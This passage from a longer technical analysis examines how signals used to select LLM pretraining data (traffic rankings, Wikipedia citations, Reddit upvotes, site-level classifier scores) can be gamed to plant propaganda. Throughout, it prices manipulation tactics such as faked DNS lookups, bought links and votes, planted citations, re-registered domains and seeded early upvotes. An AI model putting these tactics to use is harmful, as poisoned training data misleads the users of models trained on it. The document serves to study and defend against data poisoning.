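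Lookups from about 1,000 internet addresses were enough to rank a domain around 200,000 in Umbrella. Renting 10,000 addresses from a cloud provider could cost less than $1. Each address could look up many domains, so promoting a hundred would have cost little more than promoting one.

Getting a domain onto Majestic's list took $500 of purchased links and two and a half months. The domain stayed there for more than two months after the team stopped paying, because Majestic keeps links in its data for up to 120 days. The team also got a domain listed for free by exploiting flaws in other people's websites, but finding enough suitable pages took a lot of work. The fourth list, Quantcast, covered mainly US traffic and has since closed. Forged visits appeared on the company's dashboard but never produced a rank. The team reported its findings to all four companies, and none of them removed the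 test domains.

A domain keeps its rank only while the fake visits continue, but they are still far cheaper than links. The addresses needed to hold a place in Umbrella's top million for a month would have cost less than $3 at the 2018 price, even with 1,000 new ones every day. By the earlier estimate, a link farm that guarantees a place in the top million by PageRank costs up to $2,180.

### How Tranco dilutes a brief manipulation

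Le Pochat and colleagues created Tranco partly to make such tricks harder. A domain gets 1/r points for each day that it holds rank r on a list, and none for a day when it is missing:

S(x) = Σ 1/r(x), summed over five lists and 30 days

Tranco then ranks domains by their totals. This scoring method is called the Dowdall rule. CrUX and Radar publish bands instead of exact ranks, so Tranco uses the geometric mean of a band's limits as the rank of every site in it. For example, it gives a site between ranks 1,000 and 5,000 a rank of 2,236.

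Five lists over 30 days make 150 daily rankings, so a site that always holds rank r on every list gets 150/r points. This makes it possible to convert any manipulation into an equivalent steady rank:

| Faked rank | Points | Equivalent steady rank on all five lists |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 on one list for one day | 0.0001 | 1,500,000 |
| 10,000 on one list for 30 days | 0.003 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 on all five lists for 30 days | 0.015 | 10,000 |
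| 1 on one list for one day | 1 | 150 |

Le Pochat and colleagues calculated the rank a domain needed to enter Tranco's top million on 31 October 2018, when Tranco combined four lists. The domain had to rank 11,091st on one list for one day, or 332,778th on one list for 30 days. They argue that to reach the same rank in Tranco as on a single list, an attacker would have to manipulate all four lists to the same extent, which quadruples the effort.

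A seeder who only wants to be in the top million needs much less. The team estimated that 1,000 forged page views on Alexa in one day would have been enough. Holding rank 200,000 on Umbrella for 19 days would also have been enough, at a cost of less than $2 in addresses. However, the team reached that rank on a weekend, when it takes fewer lookups. Averaging raised the cost many times over, but from only a few cents. Alexa is gone and the other sources have changed, so the present threshold is probably different.

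The last row of the table shows another weakness. The Dowdall rule gives so much weight to the top of a list that one day in first place on one list adds as much to a domain's score as a month at rank 150 on every list. This became a practical concern in late 2025, when KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that domains used to control Aisuru, a network of hundreds of thousands of hacked routers and other devices, had taken first and third place on Cloudflare Radar. The devices had recently started using Cloudflare's name servers.

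Cloudflare designed its Radar ranking to estimate how many people use a domain, but its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told KrebsOnSecurity that the ranking measured only the volume of lookups and that the company was fixing it. Cloudflare hid the Aisuru domains on its website, but one of them still topped the downloadable list. A week in first place on Radar alone would give a domain 7 points in Tranco, as many as a steady rank of about 21 on all five lists would give. KrebsOnSecurity quotes a warning about such effects on Tranco but doesn't report whether any Aisuru domain appeared there.

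### Which list is hardest to fake

Of the lists that Le Pochat and colleagues got sites onto, Majestic took the most money and time, because a site needs links from sites on many separate networks to get on it. But a developer who wants a link score can get one from Common Crawl for over 100 million domains.

Among the lists based on use, CrUX is probably the most resistant to manipulation. Its data comes from Chrome users who have turned on both history syncing and usage reporting, according to Ruth and colleagues. A fake visitor therefore needs a plausible Chrome profile as well as an internet address, and a hacked router that only looks up domain names wouldn't count. CrUX also updates monthly and groups sites into broad bands, so a seeder would find it hard to tell whether a small test had worked. This argument rests on how CrUX collects its data, since Le Pochat and colleagues didn't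 try to manipulate it. A seeder could still raise a site's rank by attracting real people, for example through advertising.

A developer could require a site to appear in both CrUX and Majestic, which would force a seeder to fake both visitors and links. Tranco's default list has no such rule, but users can generate a version that leaves out domains found on only one or a few lists. But requiring a site to appear on most or all lists would remove many legitimate sites. The four 2018 lists contained about 2.82 million different sites, and only 70,000 appeared on all four.

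### Why few training corpora use traffic

Traffic rankings seem to be rare in published training recipes. RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Olmo 3 don't list a traffic ranking among their filters. The experiments on link scores didn't test one either, so the effect of using one on a trained model is unknown.

Google has come closest, as far as public evidence shows. *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (Durrett, 2025), a set of slides for the US government's antitrust case against the company, quotes an internal email from June 2024. The sender had just received approval to use several signals from Google Search in pretraining Gemini, Google's family of models. The plan was to give more weight to authoritative pages and less to spam, and to experiment with sampling pages at different rates.

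Durrett presents this as approval to use data about users' behaviour, but the quoted passage doesn't mention visits as one of the signals. Search Engine World's *Google's Search Algorithm* gives the email's title as "PageRank for training data". The notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describe Google's PageRank signal as a measure of distance from a known good source, which makes it closer to TrustRank than to the original PageRank. The notes separately mention a popularity signal that uses Chrome data.

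Google may not have used either signal in a finished model. U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google pretrains Gemini on pages from its own crawl. According to search consultant Marie Haynes's summary of the ruling, Google considered pretraining on click and search data but decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost. Google could still have used visits to choose which pages to train on.

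Other developers have to rely on public lists, which are too short. A list of one million could cover at most 3% of the domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. CrUX is longer, but it counts subdomains separately and puts its last 8 million or so entries in a single band. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) used Tranco to study security problems on popular sites, but estimated how common such problems were across the web using Common Crawl, which may reach more of the less popular sites.

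A global ranking also puts smaller countries at a disadvantage. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) took the 50 most visited sites in each of 20 EU countries from SimilarWeb, a commercial traffic service. On average, only 45% of a country's 50 sites were in Tranco's top 1,000. If a developer gave extra weight only to those 1,000 sites, more than half of a typical EU country's most visited sites would get none.

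Even a perfect traffic ranking wouldn't measure the value of a site's text. In the thread started by Behrendt, Nagel points out that Common Crawl stores YouTube's web pages, which contain little text, but not the videos people go there to watch. Lists based on name lookups also include many names that have no website. In 2018, only 49% of Umbrella's entries returned a working page.

Popularity also doesn't show that a site is accurate. Loth and colleagues found that 704 (26%) of their 2,672 domains, nearly all of which have known credibility problems, were in Tranco's top million, including 56 in the top 10,000. Less than 1% of all domains in Common Crawl's graph are in the top million. Part of the difference arises because raters mostly review sites that people read, but a bonus for traffic would still help many unreliable sites.

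Traffic may be more useful for deciding which sites to review. A site that publishes thousands of articles a day but is missing from CrUX is unusual, and a reviewer could check whether it is a propaganda network or a public archive with few visitors. A seeder could still avoid review by publishing a few articles a day on each of a thousand sites.

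## Citation in Wikipedia as a mark of quality

A citation in Wikipedia shows that an editor thought a page could support a claim, which seems a better reason to train on the page than the fact that someone visited it. Some developers have built filters from such citations, but these filters work less directly than they may appear to and are easy to confuse with two other uses of Wikipedia.

### Articles, style and citations

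*LLaMA* (2023), which describes the first of Meta's Llama models, reports all three uses.

The simplest way to use Wikipedia as a mark of quality is to train on its own articles. They made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training mix and were repeated about 2.45 times during training, while most other text was used once. Someone who plants a false sentence in an article benefits from that repetition. The link beside the sentence doesn't matter, because the LLaMA team removed links from the articles.

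Wikipedia can also be used to score web pages by how closely their text resembles its own. The LLaMA team did this with *CCNet*, a tool that Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built for 48 languages. For each language, they trained a small model on Wikipedia to predict the next word or piece of a word from the four before it. They measured each web page's perplexity, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and split the pages into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text mostly landed in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also blog comments and specialist forums whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues kept the tail because some of it could be useful.

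This score filters pages by content and ignores who published them, so a seeder can satisfy it by writing like an encyclopedia. Newer filters have a similar weakness. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style, and all three quality classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages higher average scores than the originals.

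The LLaMA team trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited as references in Wikipedia from random web pages, then discarded every page that the classifier didn't label as a reference.

### From cited pages to a filter

*LLaMA* gives few details of the classifier. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, explain how they rebuilt it for an open copy of the LLaMA training data:

1. They took a copy of the English Wikipedia from spring 2023 and extracted 38 million web addresses from it.
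2. They downloaded 300,000 of those pages and cleaned the text.
3. They trained a classifier on these pages. It looks at which words a page contains but not at their order.
4. They applied it to English pages from five Common Crawl archives and dropped every page that scored below 0.25. This left a corpus of about the same size as LLaMA's, which seems to be why they chose that cutoff.

In the last step, the filter scores each page by its words and ignores the site's name. A page that Wikipedia cites may become one of 300,000 examples of good text, which changes the classifier's scoring very slightly, but the filter can still reject that page. A page on a site that Wikipedia has never cited passes if its words are similar to those of the cited pages.

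The examples may also differ from what the editors approved. Weber and colleagues downloaded the pages in 2023, so if a domain had changed hands since an editor cited it, the new owner's text could have become an example of good writing.

### Results, and current practice

There is little sign that the citation classifier improved models. Weber and colleagues trained models with 468 million parameters on 19 differently filtered web datasets, three of which had been filtered with the classifier. The models trained on those three had normalised average benchmark scores of 0.127, 0.130 and 0.133, among the bottom four. The best model, trained on RefinedWeb, scored 0.165. The datasets also differed in their other filters, so the classifier may not have caused the low scores. Two of the three models were the best of all 19 at predicting text from The Pile, which contains many books and academic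 papers, so the classifier may have shifted the training data towards formal prose.

Developers now mostly choose their good examples in other ways. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report that FineWeb-Edu's makers had a large language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. The DataComp-LM team combined examples largely written by GPT-4 with high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) takes its good examples from corpora that other teams had already filtered. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which covers an Arabic corpus, includes Wikipedia's articles in its classifier data but not the pages they cite.

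No developer of a 2025 or 2026 corpus seems to have reported training a classifier on cited pages, though those who keep their recipes secret could still do so. Anyone can still download RedPajama's second version, which includes older classifier scores for each document. For English, the examples of good text used to train the classifiers include pages that Wikipedia cites. For French, German, Italian and Spanish, they include only Wikipedia's own articles, so a planted citation has no effect on those scores.

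### How many planted citations would move the classifier

RedPajama used about one in every 127 of the web addresses it extracted from Wikipedia. If it chose them at random, someone would have to plant about 127 citations in Wikipedia, on average, to get one page into the examples.

Suppose the seeder wants the filter to accept a kind of page that Wikipedia otherwise never cites, such as lists of slogans. If the classifier recognises these pages perfectly and was trained on equal numbers of cited and random pages, its score for a list of slogans is the number of such lists among the cited pages divided by the number in the whole training set. To reach a score of 0.25, the seeder needs one list among the cited pages for every three among the random pages.

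| Share of ordinary web pages that are of this kind | Random examples | Cited examples needed | Planted citations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 127,000 |
| 0.1% | 300 | 100 | 12,700 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 10 | 1,270 |

The real classifier looks only at single words, so it would learn a new kind of page less easily than this, and ten examples among 600,000 might have no noticeable effect. Even the smallest figure in the table is far larger than anything known for the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 133 links to the network in the English Wikipedia. At RedPajama's sampling rate, those links would supply about one example.

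The citation classifier is hard to corrupt, but someone planting false text rarely needs to corrupt it. A false news article uses much the same words as a true one, so a filter that accepts news will usually accept both. The classifier therefore offers very little protection against competently written planted text.

A developer could instead admit every domain that Wikipedia cites. This would be a true source signal and would keep out sites that nobody has cited, but a single citation would admit a whole site. The links that DFRLab found, across all languages, pointed to 162 of the network's sites, and this rule would admit them all. Whatever the price of a citation, getting a site past this rule would cost less than a thousandth as much as reaching the smallest figure in the table. A seeder who bought an expired domain that Wikipedia already cites wouldn't need to edit Wikipedia at all.

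### How long a poor source survives

How hard it is to get past a domain rule depends on how long a bad citation stays in place. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) studied this in the English edition in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. They used Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources, which then covered 356 domains, and treated 54 of them as risky. Editors had blacklisted 18 of these and "deprecated" the other 36, meaning they had agreed that articles should generally not cite them.

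The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 domains fell from 0.95% before the list existed to 0.17% by March 2022. The median lifetime of a reference to a risky source also fell, from 146 days in the year before editors classified the source as risky to 45 days in the year after, and the 75th percentile fell from 248 days to 176. These figures appear to leave out references that nobody removed, so the typical bad reference probably lasts longer.

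At the median rates, a seeder would have to add a citation about eight times to keep it in place for a year if the source had been classified as risky, but only two or three times otherwise. Registering a new domain for $10 would therefore be an easy way to make the citations last longer again.

Editors have been much less successful with sources they haven't discussed. Baigutanova and colleagues also checked an outside list of 791 false, misleading, clickbait and satirical news sites. The share of articles citing at least one of these sites was 0.65% before Wikipedia's list existed. It was the same in 2022, when it amounted to about 42,000 articles. Some of those citations are presumably legitimate, such as those in an article about a satirical magazine.

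Popular articles are better protected against risky sources. Over the ten years of the study, the odds that an article's share of risky references had fallen were 9.6 times as high for the most viewed articles as for random ones. None of the ten most viewed articles in any topic cited a risky source in 2022. Risky sources were more common in biographies and articles about the media than in science articles. Someone planting a citation would probably have the most success in the biography of an obscure person, and a rule that counts all citations equally would treat it the same as one in the article on the Second World War. Readers are unlikely to notice, since earlier research found that only 0.3% of visitors click on a citation.

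Blacklisting is the strongest protection. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the software refuses any edit that adds a link to a blacklisted site. But editors usually reserve blacklisting for spam, and deprecating a site is a weaker measure. Existing links can also take a long time to remove. When editors decided in February 2026 to blacklist Archive.today, which stores copies of web pages, they had about 695,000 links to remove, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*.

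A developer could make the signal harder to manipulate by counting only citations that had stayed in place for six months. Going by the lifetimes above, that would exclude about three quarters of the removed references to sources already classified as risky, and somewhat more than half of those to sources not yet classified. Citations to an honest new site would still count, but only after six months. The rule would not exclude bad references that editors never notice.

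### Links to the Pravda network

DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. These are the counts they give by language:

| Wikipedia edition | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

DFRLab describes the pattern as strategic, but the counts don't show who added the links or why. Many may come from ordinary editors who needed a source for a local event. Most of the links go to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, and many of those in the Russian edition support biographies, chronologies and articles on regional politics. The Ukrainian edition cites Pravda sites in articles that record Russian military losses, which someone planting pro-Russian links would have little reason to write.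 A rule that admits cited domains would admit these sites whatever the motive for the links.

The count dates from March 2025. Nobody seems to have published a later one, so it isn't known how many of the links editors have since removed. In December 2019, after a proposal by a single editor, the English edition's editors banned two other pro-Kremlin sites, southfront.org and news-front.info, and then removed most of the references to them, according to European Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*.

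Decisions like this don't automatically apply to other language editions. According to Wikipedia's own account, an EU team that tracks Russian disinformation reported in 2022 that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, according to the same account. Smaller editions also have fewer people to check references. The Bashkir Wikipedia has as many links to Pravda sites as the French one, which is many times larger.

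Small Wikipedia editions are also easier to influence through their text. Wenzek and colleagues trained their English model on about 45 times as much Wikipedia text as their Gujarati model, so a planted paragraph would have about 45 times as much weight in the Gujarati model as in the English one.

A developer could count only citations from the English edition, which would exclude 93% of the links to the Pravda network. The sites cited in the other 133 links would still qualify, and many honest local newspapers in other languages would lose their only citations.

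## Upvotes on social platforms as a filter

Reddit users post links in communities called subreddits, where other users can upvote a link with one click. Citing a page in Wikipedia requires an edit, which other editors may undo. OpenAI used Reddit upvotes to choose the training data for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and Reddit votes still have some influence on newer corpora.

### WebText and its copies

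*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used Reddit karma to select web pages. The researchers wanted to avoid the unintelligible pages they had found in Common Crawl, but checking pages by hand would have cost too much. Instead, they collected every outside page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, meaning at least 3 more upvotes than downvotes. They treated this score as a rough sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

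The rule produced 45 million links. The team extracted the text, removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, and called the result WebText. OpenAI never released it, so others rebuilt it:

| Corpus | Dates of the Reddit posts | Documents | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Up to December 2017 | About 8 million | 40 GB |
| OpenWebText | Up to December 2017 | 8,013,769 | 40 GB |
| OpenWebText2 | 2005 to April 2020 | 17,103,059 | 66 GB |

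Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made the first copy of WebText, according to EleutherAI's *WebText Background*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, made the second and included it in The Pile.

OpenWebText2, the second copy, has a weaker rule than the original. According to EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication*, it adds up the scores of all posts that link to the same page. A Reddit post starts with a score of 1, its author's own vote, so three posts that nobody else votes on can add up to 3.

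GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight language modelling datasets. But Radford and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on pages chosen without votes, so it is unclear how much the votes helped.

### Upvoted answers as examples of good text

Rebuilding WebText would be much harder today. Reddit restricted automated access to its pages in mid-2024 and has since sued Anthropic, Perplexity and others over scraping, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Hugging Face's *OpenWebText2* page now marks the dataset as defunct because its source data is unavailable.

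Votes now influence filtering mainly through the DataComp-LM text classifier. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained it on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web pages. About half of the good examples came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum for simple explanations. Each of these paired a question with its highest-scoring answer. The question needed a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer needed a score of at least 5. Li and colleagues name three later projects that built on their benchmark or filtering methods: Nemotron-CC, Olmo-2 and WebOrganizer.

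As with the classifier trained on Wikipedia's citations, a seeder would gain almost nothing by getting one planted answer into the examples. The examples probably work more because of their question-and-answer format than because of the votes. When Li and colleagues used OpenWebText2 as the good examples instead, the trained model's CORE score fell from 41.0 to 34.7, below the 38.3 they got without a classifier.

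### Thresholds of 3, 10 and 100

Under the original WebText rule, a link needs only two votes besides its submitter's. A higher threshold makes it harder to plant links but also excludes more links that people shared in good faith.

Requiring a score of at least 3 probably keeps between a quarter and a half of all links. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, found that at least half of the Reddit posts they followed ended with a score of 2 or less. EleutherAI collected 69.5 million pages for OpenWebText2 and kept 17.1 million, about a quarter, after applying the threshold and removing near-duplicates.

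For higher thresholds, the table assumes that the share of links scoring at least *s* is *s* to the power of −*a*. Keeping half the links at a threshold of 3 gives *a* = 0.63, and keeping a quarter gives *a* = 1.26. Real scores are also very uneven but may not follow this curve closely.

| Threshold | Extra votes per link | Links lost | Votes for 250 planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50–75% | 500 |
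| 10 | 9 | 77–95% | 2,250 |
| 100 | 99 | 95–99.7% | 24,750 |

If a vote cost 10 cents, lifting 250 pages over the threshold would cost $50 at 3 karma and $2,475 at 100. Raising the threshold from 3 to 100 makes manipulation about fifty times as expensive, but it also reduces the number of legitimate links by a factor of between 9 and 84. The higher threshold may therefore offer no better a tradeoff between deterring manipulation and keeping legitimate links.

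A high upvote threshold also excludes links from small communities. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of people on such sites only read. By that rule, a subreddit with 900 readers has about 90 who vote, so none of its links can reach 100 upvotes even if every voter upvotes them.

Karma has one advantage over link scores, because a seeder has to buy votes for every page. One good link can raise the rank of a whole site, but getting 2,000 pages to 3 karma takes 4,000 votes, or $400 at the same hypothetical price. At its 2024 rate of about 6,000 articles a day, the Pravda network would have needed 12,000 votes a day. It would also have had to post every article on Reddit, where moderators might have noticed.

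### How one early vote attracts others

A seeder may not need to supply all the votes, because people tend to follow earlier ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an early upvote, an early downvote or neither. An early upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An early downvote had little lasting effect because other users corrected it.

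According to MIT News, the effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Politics is also the subject that state-backed seeders care about most.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit in 2013 and 2014. Their program randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. Not counting the program's own vote, an upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and made the post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A downvote lowered the score by 5%.

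The two experiments disagree about comments. Glenski and Weninger found that an upvote had no significant effect on the average score of comments on Reddit. They point out that the other site listed comments by time, while Reddit ranks them by votes and hides many of them. The Reddit result for posts is more relevant to a filter like WebText's, which uses posts.

An 11% gain adds more points to a popular link than to an unpopular one. One early vote could push a post that would have ended with a score of 91 past 100, but a post that would have ended at 1 would still need more votes, real or fake, to reach 3. Glenski and Weninger found the largest effects among high-scoring posts. Herding therefore makes high thresholds easier to pass, as long as the planted page appeals to real readers.

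The size of a community also affects how easily its votes can be manipulated. Vice reported on an experiment, funded by Radio Free Asia, in which researchers used fake Reddit accounts. They easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a computer security forum, but had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, where they could still push a post down from 70 points to 30.

Downvotes create a risk that link scores don't have. A link with exactly 3 karma drops out of a WebText-style corpus after a single downvote, so someone planting propaganda can remove other people's pages as well as add new ones. On a contested subject, removing the best rebuttals might be easier than getting propaganda accepted.

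### The votes and accounts that Reddit removes

Glenski and Weninger used a program to cast almost 62,000 votes on Reddit posts and were confident that Reddit had counted them all. The program spread its votes at random, which makes it harder to detect than someone who keeps promoting the same site. Reddit has also changed its defences since then.

In June 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. PPC Land also reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day for spam or harmful automation. In July, Reddit said it had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. It also said users saw 20% less spam, but reports differ on the comparison period. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) compares the figure with a year earlier, while Engadget's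 *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares it with the previous quarter.

Two million votes a day would be enough to lift a million links to 3 karma, or 20,000 links to 100. But the figures cover only the votes Reddit caught. If it catches 90% of fake votes, about 220,000 a day still count, enough to lift 110,000 links to 3 karma. Most fake votes presumably promote products or posts on Reddit itself, so probably far fewer would affect a training corpus. Revoking fake votes protects a corpus only if Reddit revokes them before the developer copies the scores.

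Some people already post on Reddit to influence AI systems. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum accuse companies that sell peptides and hormone treatments of secretly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the posts. The companies may be targeting only the chatbots' live search, but the posts could also end up in training data.

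### What a vote measures

An upvote shows that someone in a particular community liked a post, though the voter may not have opened the link. PPC Land mentions an old joke among Reddit users about people who comment at length on articles they haven't read, and voting takes less effort than commenting.

Votes also depend on how many people see a post. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) studied r/popular, one of Reddit's default feeds, and concluded that its ranking probably uses a post's age, its upvotes and the rate of new comments. A post that does well early ranks higher, which gives it more chances to collect votes. Two equally good articles can end up with very different vote counts because one was posted at a busy hour.

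The WebText rule favours subjects that Reddit's users discuss, and it gives no score to a page that nobody has posted. WebText also favours English, since its cleaning removed pages in other languages. Some of the busiest subreddits in Glenski and Weninger's sample were for pictures, videos and joke images, which contain little text to train on.

People also tend to join communities that share their views. A false article that favors a political group can get two genuine upvotes from its members within minutes, and under the rule those votes count the same as two from a forum of chemists. Someone who plants such an article with a sympathetic audience may therefore need no fake accounts.

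### Ways to make votes harder to fake

One option is to give less weight to votes from new or suspicious accounts. If a vote from a new account counted for a tenth of a normal one, a seeder using new accounts would need 20 votes per link instead of two. However, honest newcomers would lose the same share of their influence, and a patient seeder could create accounts years in advance or buy old ones. Only Reddit, or a company it shares data with, could apply such a rule, because OpenWebText2's records contain scores but not voters' names. Judging accounts from the outside has also become harder because Reddit now lets users hide their posting history. PPC Land reports that moderators saw bot farms exploiting this in 2025.

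A developer could instead require at least 3 karma in each of three communities. OpenWebText2's records list the subreddit and score of every post, so anyone who still has a copy could try this. By itself, the rule would only raise the number of extra votes needed from two to six. It would help more if each community had active moderators who might remove the post. Since anyone can start a subreddit, the developer would have to count only established ones with different members. The rule would exclude specialist pages most often, because an article on repairing church organs, for example, may interest only one community.

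A developer could help those pages by setting the threshold relative to each community, for example by keeping the top tenth of links from every subreddit, however few votes they had. But this would reward seeders for targeting small forums, where the researchers in Vice's report found it easiest to push posts to the top.

The strongest protection is to use only votes cast before the rule became public. WebText's links end in December 2017, more than a year before Radford and colleagues described the rule, so nobody could have been voting to get a page into WebText. Some of those votes were surely fake, but they served other purposes. OpenWebText2 runs to April 2020 and records the date of each post, so a developer could leave out posts made after the rule was published. The scores of older posts would still include votes cast after that date, unless the scores were copied before it.

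An old vote, like an old Wikipedia citation, may point to a site that changed hands before anyone downloaded the page. EleutherAI downloaded the pages for OpenWebText2 years after many of the votes. Where Common Crawl has a copy from around the date of the post, a developer could use that instead. But a corpus of such copies would lack later events and newer sites, so it could supplement a current web crawl but not replace one.

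## Scoring a site from its pages, and platforms with many authors

Most websites have few links, visitors, citations or upvotes, so developers can't use signals that depend on other people to tell them apart. But a developer who runs a text classifier already has a score for every page, and can combine a site's page scores into a score for the site. This site score is only partly a source signal, because it is based on text the site's owner writes. It still works like one, because two identical pages can get different weights if the rest of their sites differ.

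### Four ways to combine page scores

Suppose a classifier scores each of a site's nine 200-token notices at 0.2 and its one 8,200-token essay at 0.9.

| Method | Site score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the pages | 0.27 |
| Median page | 0.20 |
| Share of pages above 0.5 | 10% |
| Mean weighted by tokens | 0.77 |

The weighted mean describes the text a model would train on, and most of this site's text is the essay. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a token-weighted mean to measure the quality of subsets of its web text. The other three methods describe a typical page, which is more useful for deciding whether to crawl another page.

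A page score can itself be an average. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which covers about 322 million documents, splits each document into 512-token chunks, scores each chunk and averages the scores. A bad passage may therefore barely lower a long page's score, just as a bad page may barely lower a large site's. If nine chunks score 0.8 and a planted one scores 0.1, the page still scores 0.73.

### Why small sites need a correction

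A small site can get an extreme average by luck. If 30% of all pages are good and each page's quality is independent of the others, 2.7% of three-page sites will have only good pages, compared with 0.0006% of ten-page sites. Ranking sites by plain averages would therefore put many tiny sites at the top.

The usual correction, called shrinkage, pulls each site's average towards the average for the whole web:

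adjusted score = (n × site average + k × web average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of pages and k sets the strength of the correction. It works as if every site had k extra pages of average quality. The table compares a site of 3 pages averaging 0.9 with one of 3,000 pages averaging 0.7, when the web average is 0.3:

| k | 3 pages averaging 0.9 | 3,000 pages averaging 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
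| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.3 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The larger site moves ahead once k exceeds about 1.5. In theory, the best k is the variance of scores within sites divided by the variance between them. Ostendorff measured both on 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). Across ten classifiers, 43% to 62% of the variance in page scores was between hosts, which gives a k of 0.6 to 1.3. By this measure, the three-page site should stay narrowly ahead.

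In the same study, Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, also measured how well a few of a host's pages predict the share of good pages among the rest. The correlation was 0.53 for three pages and 0.57 for five, and it levelled off at 15 to 20 pages. Squaring 0.53 gives a weight of 0.28 for a score based on three pages, which corresponds to a k of about 8. This conversion is rough, since 0.53 is a rank correlation and the remaining pages are themselves a sample. But it suggests that a site score based on a threshold needs more shrinkage than one based on a mean. With a k of 8, the three-page site falls well behind.

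Some of the difference between hosts' scores comes from language rather than quality. The DataComp-LM classifier learned from English examples, and Ostendorff found that it gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English hosts. Pulling every site's score towards a single average for the whole web would carry this error into the site scores, so each language needs its own average.

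A cruder option is to leave small sites out. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024) scored only domains with at least 25 pages in its sample, which left 9,841 domains. Such a cutoff may exclude a Village museum's site without stopping a seeder, who can easily publish 25 pages.

### Site scores in use

Common Crawl now publishes scores of this kind. Its *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes labels, based on IBM's classifiers, that mark which pages pass a quality filter and how closely they match four topics, including medicine. The labels are available for both pages and hosts.

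The host version shows that a site can score high on a topic without being an authority on it. Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations Examples* (2026) lists the ten most central hosts with a medical score above 0.5 in one crawl from 2021. Walmart's site has the highest medical score of the ten, at 0.88, presumably because it sells a lot of medicine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gets 0.69. A developer who used this score to choose reliable health information would favour Walmart over the CDC.

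Ostendorff proposes using page scores to steer the crawl. In his simulations, the crawler fetched three pages from each host, scored them, and then crawled the best-scoring hosts in full. It collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all hosts equally, though the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew. Favouring central hosts, which is roughly what Common Crawl does, hardly helped. In a real crawl from early 2024, the share of a host's pages that Common Crawl had fetched had almost no correlation with their quality (−0.08). Ostendorff estimates that the crawl missed 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had.

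His method would also be much cheaper to exploit. A seeder who wants a larger crawl budget today needs inbound links or more domains. Under the new method, three good pages would be enough, which would cost three cents at a hypothetical price of one cent per page. The simulations drew the three pages from those Common Crawl had already fetched, but a live crawler would have to find them through the site's own links and site map, both of which the owner controls. Ostendorff didn't test the method against seeders or train any models on the pages it selected.

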